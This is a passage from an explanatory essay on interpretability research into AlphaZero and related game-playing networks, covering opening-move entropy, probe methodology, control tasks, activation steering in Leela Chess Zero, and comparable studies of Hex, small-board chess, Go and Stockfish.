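The human figure for 1400–1800 is about what one would get if 94% of games began with 1. e4 and the rest with one other move. Over five centuries, human players went from little more than one effective first move to nearly four. AlphaZero narrowed from 20 to seven or eight, which is still about twice the figure for modern grandmasters.

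The first move is also an unusually open choice for AlphaZero. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, the prior's entropy over the first 20 plies of ordinary chess is equivalent to about 4.2 candidate moves per ply, compared with 26 if every legal move were equally likely. For the 20 plies after 1. e4, the entropy is equivalent to 20 billion equally likely lines, compared with nearly seven trillion after 1. Nf3. This matches the view of human players, who regard 1. Nf3 as less forcing.

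### Why the numbers move in opposite directions

An untrained network spreads its probabilities almost evenly, so its entropy starts near the maximum and can only fall. The human records start near the minimum, so their entropy had almost no room to fall. The opposite trends therefore reflect the two starting points more than how people and networks learn.

The human equivalent of an untrained network would be somebody who had just learned the rules, and the database contains few games by such players. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the historical games mostly record the collective knowledge of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's data include its "beginner-level" games and come from a single evolving strategy.

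Entropy also depends on whether it is measured for a group or a single player. If half of all players always open with 1. e4 and the other half always open with 1. d4, the entropy of their combined first moves is 1 bit, even though each player's own entropy is zero. Human entropy may have risen partly because different players came to specialise in different openings. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) avoids this problem by calculating the entropy of each player's own openings, using fast games on Lichess by players ranging from beginners to grandmasters. Following such players from their first games would give a fairer comparison with AlphaZero.

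Training also keeps the entropy of AlphaZero's move probabilities up, because random noise makes up a quarter of the prior that guides each self-play search. Every first move therefore keeps some probability in the trained network, as McGrath and colleagues note in the preprint.

The effect of the noise can be roughly estimated. If AlphaZero without noise would give 40% to 1. e4, 30% to 1. d4 and 15% each to 1. c4 and 1. Nf3, the entropy would be 1.87 bits, the same as in modern human play. If the noise spread a quarter of the visits evenly over all 20 moves, the entropy would rise to 3.03 bits, slightly more than in any of the three runs.

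The real effect is probably smaller, because the search soon stops exploring moves that turn out badly. After the first five plies of the Ruy Lopez, for example, the trained networks give all but three of Black's replies a combined prior of only about 5%, despite the same noise. If the noise spread only 5% of the visits at the first move, the entropy would be 2.20 bits. But more of the noise's effect should remain at the first move, because a pointless move such as 1. a3 hurts White very little, while many replies to the Ruy Lopez lose a pawn or a piece.

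AlphaZero's figures lie between these two estimates. The journal version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero plays more diverse moves than people do, but much of the extra diversity at the first move could be noise. Training a finished network a little longer with the noise switched off, and measuring how far the entropy falls, could test this.

The paper also cautions against reading much into the prior's swing towards 1. d4 late in training, because the network learned from quick games with added randomness.

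The oldest human figure is also uncertain, mainly because people chose which games to record. According to *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016), they recorded only interesting games before the 1950s. If they found the open, attacking games that often follow 1. e4 more interesting, 1. e4 is overrepresented in the records. The small sample of 135 games matters less, since a standard correction for missing rare moves would add at most about 0.1 bits.

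### The shift between 25,000 and 60,000 steps

AlphaZero's opening preferences narrowed unevenly during training. For about 25,000 steps, the prior at the starting position stayed roughly uniform. The moves 1. e4 and 1. d4 then both became popular within about 30,000 steps. The shift to 1. e4 took only 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run.

Black's replies to 1. e4 changed just as quickly. McGrath and colleagues grouped together the four most familiar: 1... e5, 1... c5 (the Sicilian), 1... e6 (the French) and 1... c6 (the Caro-Kann). Black has 20 legal replies, so these four begin with 20% of the prior. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, their share grew to 80%. This would reduce the effective number of replies from 20 to about nine, even if the network divided that 80% evenly among the four and the remaining 20% evenly among the other 16.

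After 1. e4 e5, the prior first shifted towards two moves for White, 2. Nf3 and 2. d4, then away from 2. d4 almost as quickly. Both moves attack Black's pawn on e5. The usual objection to 2. d4 is that after 2... exd4 3. Qxd4, Black can play 3... Nc6, which brings out a knight and forces the queen to move again. Perhaps the network learned the benefit of a second pawn in the centre before it learned this drawback, although the researchers didn't test that.

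The shift begins while the network is still learning how much material matters and is starting to take account of mobility. The authors suggest that by then the network has learned enough about the pieces for a sensible opening to bring an advantage, so 1. e4 leads to better results than 1. f3. This is plausible because when both sides regularly give pieces away, the first move has almost no effect on the result, and the search has little basis for favoring one opening over another. But a general improvement in play could also have produced both changes, so the timing doesn't prove that the concepts caused the new openings.

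In 2017, Silver and colleagues examined the 12 openings that people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database. They reported that AlphaZero discovered each of them independently and played it frequently during self-play. Because they chose the openings for their popularity with people, their result can't show how much of AlphaZero's repertoire would look strange to a human player. The supplementary plots in the preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* have a similar limitation, because they leave out any move that no human in the data had played.

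### The Ruy Lopez

The most detailed comparison concerns Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. The two main replies are 3... a6, which asks the bishop to retreat or capture the knight, and 3... Nf6, the Berlin Defence. Many experts now consider them equally good. McGrath and colleagues looked at the prior in four training runs after a million steps:

| Training run | 3... Nf6 (Berlin) | 3... a6 | 3... Bc5 |
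|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on the Berlin and two on 3... a6, each with a strong preference even though the moves are about equally good. If all the remaining replies count as one, each run has between 1.4 and 1.7 effective replies. Averaging the four priors gives 49% for the Berlin, 45% for 3... a6 and an effective number of 2.5. The average is therefore more varied than any single run, much as a group of people can play a variety of openings even if each person has a favourite.

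Human players took a long time to settle on the Berlin. Leading players used it in the nineteenth century, but it fell out of favour because it seemed passive, and 3...a6 had the better reputation for most of the twentieth century. Doggers recounts that the Berlin became popular at the top level only after Kramnik used it successfully against Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. In the training run that McGrath and colleagues plot beside grandmaster play, AlphaZero adopts the Berlin after only about 100,000 steps.

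The difference between human and machine that the preprint presents as notable depends on which run is plotted. The researchers plotted a run in which AlphaZero chose the Berlin. If they had plotted one of the other two, AlphaZero would have seemed to agree with the traditional human preference for 3... a6. The same caution applies to *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, which reported in 2020 that AlphaZero strongly preferred the Berlin and compared this with the human consensus that the defence is solid. The later table shows that such a preference can depend on the random starting point.

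The training loop may explain why one reply becomes so dominant in each run. If one of two equally good moves gains a higher prior probability by chance, the search visits it more often and the network learns to reproduce those visits, so nothing restores the balance. A slight error in the value estimate could widen the gap, because the search would repeatedly favour the same move. The learning rate also first drops at 100,000 steps, which may help preserve whichever preference has formed by then.

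McGrath and colleagues argue that the split supports the human view that neither reply has a definite advantage. That seems reasonable, but the prior doesn't directly measure how good a move is. Comparing each network's value estimates after 3... a6 and after 3... Nf6 would be a stronger test. If the estimates were nearly equal in all four runs, the preferences would reflect little difference in the moves' estimated strength. If each network's estimate were clearly higher after its preferred move, the runs would differ on which reply is better.

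### Is there a natural path?

The authors chose the Ruy Lopez as one of many examples of preferences that change from run to run. They take the split as evidence that there are several paths to mastery, even for AlphaZero. Tomašev similarly told Doggers that the agreement between training runs is "by no means absolute".

The concepts develop in much the same way across training runs. The journal version describes a natural sequence in which piece values come first, basic openings follow in a short burst, and a long period of refinement comes last. The runs differ most clearly where several moves are about equally good. There may therefore be a natural order for learning the basics of chess but no natural choice between the Berlin and 3... a6.

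Four runs are too few to say much more than this. A two-two split is compatible with anywhere from about 7% to 93% of runs coming to prefer the Berlin. All four runs also had the same design, so they can't show which parts of the sequence a different kind of learner would share. The comparison with people covers only openings, as the middlegame and endgame would have needed another way of estimating human preferences.

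The history of human openings is an imperfect record of how well people understood chess, because taste also influenced what they played. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) describes this influence. Eighteenth-century players wanted to win with style. Refusing a gambit, an offer of material, could seem ungentlemanly, and few players opened with the queen's pawn. By the 1927 world championship match, almost every game began with the Queen's Gambit Declined. The entropy of the first moves in that match must have been close to zero, so even the variety of human play did not grow steadily.

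Lappo and colleagues also looked for such influences in 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019, all between players rated at least 2000. They started by assuming that players each year copy the previous year's moves in proportion to how common those moves were. They then looked for moves that became more or less popular than this would predict.

After 1. d4, human players chose the main replies, 1... d5 and 1... Nf6, more often than expected when they were rare and less often when they were common. The effect was small, at most 1.9%, but it makes sense in competition between people, because an opponent is less likely to have prepared for a rare move. AlphaZero has no such incentive in self-play, because its opponent is a copy of itself with the same experience.

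This preference for rarer moves would tend to make human choices more varied even if nobody understood chess better. But it probably doesn't explain much of the rise in first-move entropy, at least in recent decades. Lappo and colleagues found that the shares of the different first moves have stayed mostly constant since 1971, and *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* reports that they fluctuated between 1900 and 1960 and then became more stable.

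Famous players can start trends too. Lappo and colleagues cite Kramnik's success with the Berlin as an example, and they use their model to find signs of the same effect in the Najdorf Sicilian, where the spread of 6. h3 followed its results among the 50 highest-rated players. If Kramnik had prepared a different defence for his 2000 match, the Berlin might have stayed unfashionable for much longer, even though it would have been just as good.

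The finding about 6. h3 also raises a problem for future comparisons, because recent human openings are no longer independent of what machines play. Strong chess engines popularised small pawn moves like this one, and top players, who often have teams studying the engines' suggestions, may have passed them on to everyone else. The human entropy of 1.87 bits comes from the end of the twentieth century, well before AlphaZero, so AlphaZero's games can't have influenced it.

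## Does a readable concept mean that the network has it and uses it?

If a probe can predict king safety from block 10, the concept is decodable there, but AlphaZero may not represent it or use it. King safety is decodable if a probe can predict Stockfish's king safety score from the activations in positions it was not trained on. The network represents king safety if some part of the activations varies with the safety of the king itself, even in positions where the features that usually accompany it are missing. The network uses king safety if changing that part of the activations would change its moves or its evaluation.

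Probes show only that a concept can be decoded from the network. In the preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation and can't show causation. A network can also contain information that it never uses, so *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* added behavioural tests to its probes of a Hex-playing network. Value regression has the same limitation.

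### Stand-ins for a concept

A probe may succeed by reading a different feature that correlates with the concept. If the correlation is ρ, a linear probe that reads only this feature has an r-squared of ρ², so a correlation of 0.87 is enough for an r-squared of 0.75.

Stockfish's total score is a likely example. AlphaZero had no reason to learn Stockfish's formula, but it did learn to evaluate positions, and two strong programs usually agree about who is ahead. A probe could therefore predict Stockfish's score well by reading parts of AlphaZero's own evaluation. Similarly, the side with more pieces usually attacks more squares, so a probe could partly predict the mobility score from activations that encoded only material.

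McGrath and colleagues concede that they can't tell a concept from such a confounder. Testing the probes on new positions doesn't help, because the new positions come from the same archive of games, where the same features occur together. The researchers call it philosophically tricky to say whether a network is "really" computing a concept.

The problem is less serious for exact concepts that probes predict very accurately. A feature that matched check in nearly every position, including checks from across the board, would be almost equivalent to check. The score for check also rises over the early blocks, as we would expect if the network had to carry information across the board. A vague substitute, such as an exposed king, wouldn't explain that rise as well. A substitute is harder to rule out for king safety or threats, where probes explain less of the variation.

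### What a sparse probe misses

Probes can also miss information that the network has. For example, a probe can fully read the imaginary queen-capture channel described earlier only with a weight for every square, so the penalty on weights can make it miss much of that channel's information.

Suppose that the channel's activation is 1 on the queen's square whenever the queen can be captured, and leave out the probe's constant and the function σ to keep the calculation simple. If the queen can be captured on square s in a share qₛ of all positions, the weight wₛ for that square adds this to the quantity that the fitting minimises:

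qₛ(1 − wₛ)² + λwₛ

The best weight is 1 − λ/(2qₛ), or zero if qₛ is below λ/2. With λ = 0.01, the weight is zero for any square where the queen can be captured in fewer than 0.5% of positions.

Now suppose that 80% of the possible captures happen on 16 squares and the other 20% on the remaining 48. Since half the positions in a balanced set contain a possible capture, the figures (with invented frequencies) are:

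| Squares | Share of all positions, per square | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 16 common squares | 2.5% | 0.8 |
| 48 other squares | 0.21% | 0 |

The probe outputs 0.8, which counts as "yes", when the queen can be captured on a common square, and 0 in every other position. It detects 80% of the captures with no false positives, so it is right in 90% of positions and scores 0.8, although a perfect score is possible using this channel. With λ at 0.1, the other value tested for yes/no concepts, every weight would be zero.

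One remedy would be to sum each channel over the 64 squares before fitting the probe. The queen-capture channel would then need only one weight, and the probe would score 1. But the sum discards location, which matters for concepts such as a capture on e3.

McGrath and colleagues argue that probes must be sparse because there are so many activations, but they expect that better probes are possible and suggest methods such as Bayesian probing. Until someone tries these methods, a low probe score is weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

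### Facts, judgements and thresholds

Some concepts combine facts about the position with an opinion about how much they matter. Whether a file is open and contested is a fact, but Stockfish's threats score depends on both which threats exist and how many points its programmers gave each one. When a probe predicts this score poorly, the network may not encode the threats, or it may weigh them differently.

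A difference in how the network and Stockfish value threats can't by itself lower the threats score, though McGrath and colleagues offer it as one explanation for the low score. Suppose there are two kinds of threat, their numbers t₁ and t₂ vary independently with a variance of 1, and Stockfish's score is 2t₁ + t₂. If the activations encode t₁ and t₂ separately, a linear probe can apply Stockfish's weights and reach an r-squared of 1, however the network weights each kind of threat. The r-squared falls only if the activations encode only the network's own total. If that total is t₁ + 2t₂, its correlation with Stockfish's score is 4/5, and r-squared is 0.64.

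A difference in how the network and Stockfish value threats therefore explains a low probe score only if the network has already combined the threats into a single value. Separate probes for undefended pieces, safe pawn advances and the other parts of Stockfish's threat score could show whether it has.

There is no r-squared threshold above which a concept counts as present. McGrath and colleagues write that, intuitively, a sharp jump to a high score seems to be stronger evidence than the high score alone. But this intuition is not very reliable, because the penalty on the probe's weights can turn a gradual change in the activations into a sharp jump in the score.

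Their other suggestion, to look for what a probe's failures have in common, is more useful. If a probe is accurate in half of the positions and completely wrong in the rest, its middling score hides a clear pattern. For instance, a king safety probe might work only while the queens are on the board. Researchers could then split the concept in two, which would bring it closer to what the network computes.

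### Positions from human games

McGrath and colleagues used the same positions from human games for every checkpoint, which makes the scores comparable but also dependent on how humans play. Humans usually castle early and keep some pawns in front of the king, so many features of their positions correlate with king safety. If some of these correlations don't hold in AlphaZero's games, a probe that relied on them would do worse there.

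The choice could also make early checkpoints look worse than they are. After 2,000 training steps, the network has learned almost entirely from random or nearly random games, so positions from games between competent players are unlike most of what it has seen. Its activations might encode a concept more clearly in positions like those it was trained on.

Hammersborg and Strümke took the other approach in their experiments with small boards, for which no archive of human games exists. They drew positions from games among all their checkpoints and added noise to the move choices, to avoid favouring any one network. A simple check for AlphaZero would be to apply the probes fitted on human games to self-play positions. If the scores stayed about as high, the probes would be unlikely to depend on human habits.

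### What control tasks would add

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could do this by recognising the word and memorising its usual tag. Their control task gives each word a fixed random tag, so it measures how well the probe can memorise.

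The table shows the accuracy on both tasks. Selectivity is the difference between them:

| Probe | Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The small neural network is barely better than the linear probe at the real task but far better at memorising, which supports using linear probes for AlphaZero. The other comparisons are harder to interpret from accuracy alone. Probes identify parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this could be because words are easier to recognise from the first layer. Accuracy on the second layer is barely higher than on the untrained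 network, but its higher selectivity suggests that the layer has learned something about parts of speech, because a probe on it gets less help from memorising words.

AlphaZero's what-when-where plots compare a concept's score across blocks and training checkpoints. The score might rise or fall because a correlate of the concept has become easier or harder to read. The study's baselines (the raw input, the untrained network and random numbers) can't detect this.

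Chess positions rarely repeat, so a control task for AlphaZero can't assign labels to positions the way Hewitt and Liang assigned tags to words. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* solved this problem for Hex by rearranging the cells of every board in the same random way. The rearranged boards contain the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. The paper then tested how well a probe could still predict the original concept from the network's activations.

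The same trick would work less well in chess. Rearranging the squares would put pawns on the first rank and kings next to each other, and the network has never seen such positions. It would also leave the number of pieces unchanged, so a probe could still predict material from the rearranged boards. Material might therefore have a selectivity near zero even if the network computes it.

A control from a study of language models looks more promising. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from different points in a model's step-by-step reasoning and used probes to predict which copies would succeed. Copies from early points succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising how early a copy came from. The study therefore trained control probes after shuffling the correct labels among copies from the same point.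 All 50 real probes reported in the main text beat their controls.

For chess, researchers could shuffle the mobility scores among positions with the same material difference. Suppose material accounts for 40% of the variation in mobility. A control probe could then reach an r-squared of 0.4 by reading material alone. If the real probe scored 0.42, it would have found almost nothing beyond material, whereas a score of 0.7 would mean it had found much more.

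Such a control tests only for the shortcut it was designed to detect. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but a probe could pass the material test and still rely on something else that correlates with the property.

The score on a control task can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method scored 74.48% on a control task, which made the method look unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe, since the activations may also help. Similarly, a network that encodes material very clearly would make the control task for material easier.

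### Changing the position or the activations

To find out whether the network uses a concept, researchers have to change something and observe the effect. They could change the position, but it is almost impossible to change one chess concept without changing others.

McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. Suppose it is Black's turn, with the black king on e8, the black queen on e7, a white rook on e1 and nothing in between. White threatens to take the queen, and the researchers want to edit the position to remove this threat. If they move the queen off the file, Black is in check. If they move the rook, they also remove the pin and the rook's control of the file. If they add a pawn in between, they change the material and the pawn structure. Any of these side effects could explain the network's output on the edited position. Averaging over many different edits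 would help, because every edit would remove the threat but the side effects would vary.

An edited position also has no history, but AlphaZero's input includes the previous seven positions. In their work on Leela Chess Zero, Sandmann and colleagues combined each edited position with the history of the original game, although no legal move led from the last recorded position to the edited one. They repeated the experiment with two other ways of handling the history and reached the same conclusions.

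Alternatively, researchers can keep the position fixed and change the activations that a probe reads the concept from. This tests whether the network uses those activations, rather than how it would respond to a different position. McGrath and colleagues warn that the change may produce activations unlike any that occur naturally, and that the later blocks may then compute nonsense.

A sparse probe would also be a poor guide to which activations to change. In the queen-capture example, the probe has weights for only 16 squares, so erasing the activations at those squares would leave those at the other 48 intact. If play didn't change, the network might be using the other squares. If the probe had been reading a stand-in for the concept, the experiment would show the effect of the stand-in.

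McGrath and colleagues didn't carry out either kind of intervention, and outsiders can't because the trained network isn't public. Leela's networks are.

### Steering Leela Chess Zero

Sandmann and colleagues studied a Leela network with 15 layers. They first extracted move probabilities from every layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the result through the policy head.

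They applied this method to chess puzzles with one clearly winning line, and found many in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the complete network ranked another higher. They call these forgotten puzzles. In a collection of 8,648 of them, the solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3%, and the network chooses a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

Probes could still decode a later move of the winning line from the activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solves. Cutting a connection that carries this information often made the right move less likely, so the network was using the information to some extent, although it didn't determine the final choice. A concept that the network uses may therefore have no visible effect on its play.

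To find out what the layers prefer, the researchers used Stockfish 8's scores, but without fitting any probes. For each legal move m, they calculated how much the move changes a concept c, and then averaged these changes using the layer's move probabilities π(m):

Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(position after m) − c(position before m)]

Suppose a layer gives a 60% probability to a move that improves the player's king safety by 0.20 pawns and 40% to one that worsens it by 0.10. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.08 pawns.

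Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

This is still only a correlation, since a layer might prefer safe moves for some other reason. Sandmann and colleagues therefore changed the activations. For each concept and layer, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the complete network's preference for that concept. They averaged this direction over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares to get a single vector v, scaled to a length of 1. While the network was working on a puzzle, they added a multiple of v to the activations h of every square:

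h′ = h + α × (average length of h) × v

A negative α steers the network away from the concept. The researchers tried strengths from 0.25 to 1.5 in both directions, chose the best one on half of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and tested it on the other half. They repeated this with 200 random splits.

The most effective change made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. At the second-to-last layer, it raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. With α fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 additional puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. The researchers then tested this setting on the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the general set, and the network solved 71.7% of the rest.

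A large change to the activations could have many effects, so the researchers also tested 50 random directions, choosing their strengths in the same way. The safety-related directions did much better than the random ones. In all 200 splits, the best combination of concept, layer and strength used one of the four safety-related concepts.

However, steering might work simply by making captures, checks and sacrifices more likely, since nearly all the solutions (98.3%) begin with one of these moves. Sandmann and colleagues measured how closely each of Stockfish's concepts is tied to these types of move. Concepts with closer ties did tend to work better. All four safety-related concepts worked better than this relationship predicts, but the player's own king safety did so only slightly.

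Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, so it must do more than uncover solutions the network had already found. Part of the effect probably comes from a general push towards attacking moves.

### What the result means for AlphaZero

The experiment provides causal evidence that a preference described by one of Stockfish's concepts affects the moves of a network trained like AlphaZero's. This makes it more plausible that such concepts matter in AlphaZero too, but it doesn't validate the probes. Sandmann and colleagues derived their vectors from the network's output, by finding which changes would alter its choice of moves. Such a vector can change how the network responds to threats even if no part of the layer encodes Stockfish's threats score. The researchers describe Stockfish's concepts as proxies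 because they don't know how the network represents safety.

The two studies also examine different outputs, the choice of moves in the steering experiment and the evaluation of positions in the value regression for AlphaZero. The puzzles reward bold play, since the winning move is so often a sacrifice. A network that gives less weight to threats solves more puzzles, but it might well play worse in ordinary games.

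The details are even less likely to carry over to AlphaZero. Leela's network is a transformer, in which any square can receive information from any other within a single layer, while each of AlphaZero's convolutions passes information only between nearby squares. The shift towards safety in Leela's late layers is therefore weak evidence about where to look in AlphaZero's 20 blocks. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but all were transformers, and the researchers tested steering on only one.

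Threats are important in Leela's late layers, and AlphaZero could likewise use them to choose a move, even though the probe for Stockfish's threats score does worse in AlphaZero's later blocks. Those blocks might not keep the score in a form that a sparse probe can read.

The most direct test would be to steer AlphaZero itself. DeepMind's researchers could push the activations of block 10 along a king safety probe's direction and check whether the evaluation changes most in positions where a king is exposed. They would need to compare the effect with that of pushing along random directions and along the direction for material. Outsiders could try the same experiment on Leela's early networks, which were built from residual blocks like AlphaZero's.

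## Do other game-playing networks show the same pattern?

AlphaZero's trained network isn't public, so outsiders can check the findings of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* only by running similar tests on other networks. If the results agree, the findings probably don't depend on the details of one program, but a disagreement is hard to explain because the other networks also differ from AlphaZero's in size, design, training or the game they play.

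### Hex

The closest counterpart is a study of Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling cells. The first to build a chain between their own two edges of the board wins. Hex has no captures or draws. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues tested 21 checkpoints of a public network that had learned Hex on a 9 × 9 board by AlphaZero's method. The network has eight layers, and its search runs only 64 simulations per move.

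The nine concepts tested in Hex come from guides for players. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of one colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the opponent can't stop the pieces from connecting. Three larger patterns, the crescent, trapezoid and span, follow the same principle, and edge templates guarantee a connection to the side of the board. Two more concepts concern ladders, in which one player keeps threatening to connect and the other has to block each time. The last two describe cells that neither player should fill. A dead cell can't affect the result whoever fills it, and a captured cell in effect already belongs to one player.

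For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, about 2,000 for fitting the probe and 500 for testing it. They placed the pattern on an empty board and added random opposing pieces. For the boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's pieces. They also made a short-term version of each concept, in which chains join the pattern to the player's edges so that using it wins the game, and a long-term version without these chains. Because the pattern is the same in both, they allow a cleaner comparison of short-term and long-term concepts than chess does, where a short-term concept such as check has little in common with a long-term one such as material.

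The probes succeeded on both versions, with somewhat lower selectivity for the long-term one. The researchers then tested whether the program could use the concepts, using 100 boards for each concept. In the bridge test, the opponent plays into one of the two cells, and the program loses unless it replies in the other. In the tests for dead and captured cells, the program plays the game out against itself and must never fill the cell to pass.

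By the end of training, the program used all seven of the helpful patterns, but it still made pointless moves in about a quarter of the tests involving cells it should avoid. Lovering and colleagues point out that training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so it doesn't penalise a wasted move in a won position. These failures therefore don't prove that the network can't recognise a dead cell.

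### Does the search learn first?

In Hex, the program began to pass the tests about halfway through training, first with search and later when the network chose moves alone. Probe results also began to improve only after the complete program's test results had. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the concepts and the network then learns them by being trained to predict the search's moves. The value head could instead have learned a concept first and guided the search towards it.

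The order is plausible, but "discovers concepts" may be too strong. In the simplest bridge test, the correct reply wins immediately, so a search can find it from the rules alone by trying the cell and reaching the end of the game. The researchers acknowledge that a program could pass all the tests for the helpful patterns by blocking the opponent's nearly complete chain.

Their definition of a first improvement, the first checkpoint with a 5% increase over the starting value, may also favour the search. If the increase is relative, a pass rate that starts near zero will reach the threshold much sooner than a probe that starts at 50%.

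If the same order holds in chess, AlphaZero may have dealt with mate threats in its games before a probe could find them in its network. McGrath and colleagues probed only the network, so their dates would then overestimate how long the whole program took to learn to handle a concept. Even with search, though, the 16k version still lost pieces in bad exchanges in the games that Kramnik read.

### Depth and timing in Hex and chess

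By the end of training, probes detected short-term Hex concepts best in the final layers and long-term ones best in the middle layers. Smaller networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may appear in later layers because they need more information from across the board or because they directly affect the choice of move.

Convolutions cause some of the delay in AlphaZero, but they can't explain the delay in the Hex network, because its first layer already combines information from every cell. Working out whether a chain reaches both edges may still take several steps.

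The researchers see the same pattern in AlphaZero's plots, where check is clearest at a higher layer than material imbalance is. Mate threats also fit, since their score rises through the whole network. But Stockfish's threats score, which is surely short-term, peaks early and then drops, while the classical material difference gets easier to read in deeper layers. Chess therefore fits the pattern partly at best. The Hex result also has a weakness, because it rests on the probes' raw accuracy at each layer, without subtracting their accuracy on the control boards.

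Simple and complicated Hex concepts improved at about the same time, and the probes for many chess concepts also improved together, from about 32,000 steps. AlphaZero did learn the importance of material before that of king safety, but the evidence for that order comes from the weights in its evaluation and Kramnik's reading of its games, rather than from the probes. The Hex study didn't use anything like value regression, so it can't show whether the Hex network's evaluation began using concepts one after another.

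Halfway through training is much later than 3%, perhaps partly because the Hex network had to learn which cells are neighbours. Its input is a plain list of cells without this information, which is built into AlphaZero's convolutions from the start. In a comparison of the first layer's weights for each pair of cells, neighbouring cells began to stand out only about halfway through training, and the learned neighbours nearly matched the real ones by the 15th of 20 checkpoints.

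### Chess on small boards

Hammersborg and Strümke trained their own chess networks because few research groups can afford to train a full-sized AlphaZero. Their 4 × 5 network learned from 25,000 games and their 6 × 6 network from 200,000, far fewer than AlphaZero played. They probed for a material advantage, a threat to the opponent's queen, a mate threat and check, using 500,000 positions for each. (The paper is inconsistent about the mate threat. One description has the player to move giving mate, and another has the opponent giving it.)

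The 4 × 5 network learned to play its game almost perfectly. A complete search shows that the game is a draw with best play, and the network drew almost every game against itself. Yet the probes detected check only weakly throughout its training. The 6 × 6 network did develop a representation of check that the probes could read, and this representation kept improving until training ended.

Hammersborg and Strümke had expected the network to need the concept of check to predict legal moves, and they attribute the weak result to the different proportion of legal moves on the smaller board. A simpler reason may be that their program removes illegal moves after the network produces its output, as AlphaZero does, which would let the network ignore many of the consequences of check and still play legally. In either case, a network can play its game almost perfectly while a probe barely finds one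 of the most basic chess concepts, so a low score in AlphaZero is poor evidence of a gap in its play.

In the 6 × 6 network, queen threats and check appear mainly in the first and last layers, respectively. The researchers find this natural because check limits the available moves, which places it near the output, while a queen threat is abstract and belongs early. But a chance to take the queen also matters immediately for the choice of move, so the same reasoning could have explained the opposite result. Four concepts are too few to test this explanation.

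Timing is easier to compare. On the 4 × 5 board, the scores for all four concepts had levelled off by the end of 100 rounds. In the larger network, the scores continued to develop even after the network had found a winning style. AlphaZero's probe for Stockfish's total score levelled off at 128,000 steps, long before training ended. Whether scores level off early may therefore depend on the network's size and the game's difficulty.

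### Go and Stockfish's own network

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, compared two kinds of concept in Go. They wrote rules to detect four patterns on the board, such as walls (lines of adjacent stones). They also recorded which of 30 common Go terms a human reviewer had used in comments on each position. Probes predicted the patterns best from early layers and the reviewers' terms best from later ones.

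A network trained to imitate human games and one trained by self-play both showed this arrangement, so self-play is not necessary for it.

Tomlin and colleagues think the later layers contain more abstract ideas, similar to those in the comments. Another possibility is that reviewers mostly write about moves. A reviewer may mention a threat to capture because a player has just made one or should have answered one. If the later layers are where the network chooses a move, such comments should be easiest to predict from those layers, however abstract the terms are.

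There is less evidence about depth for Stockfish's network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed version 14.1 at the input and after the first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to predict after the hidden layer than at the input. The score for space hardly changed, but the score more than quadrupled for "winnable", a term that reduces the evaluation in endgames that are hard to win.

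A linear layer only forms weighted sums, which a linear probe could also form from the input. The gains must therefore come from the clipping that follows such layers in this network, or from the probe's difficulty in fitting the original input. The large improvement for "winnable" resembles the rise over AlphaZero's early blocks, but it is weak evidence about self-taught networks because Stockfish's network learned from the evaluations of existing engines. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), also warn that a linear probe's accuracy is a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance.

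### Do the deep layers turn "alien"?

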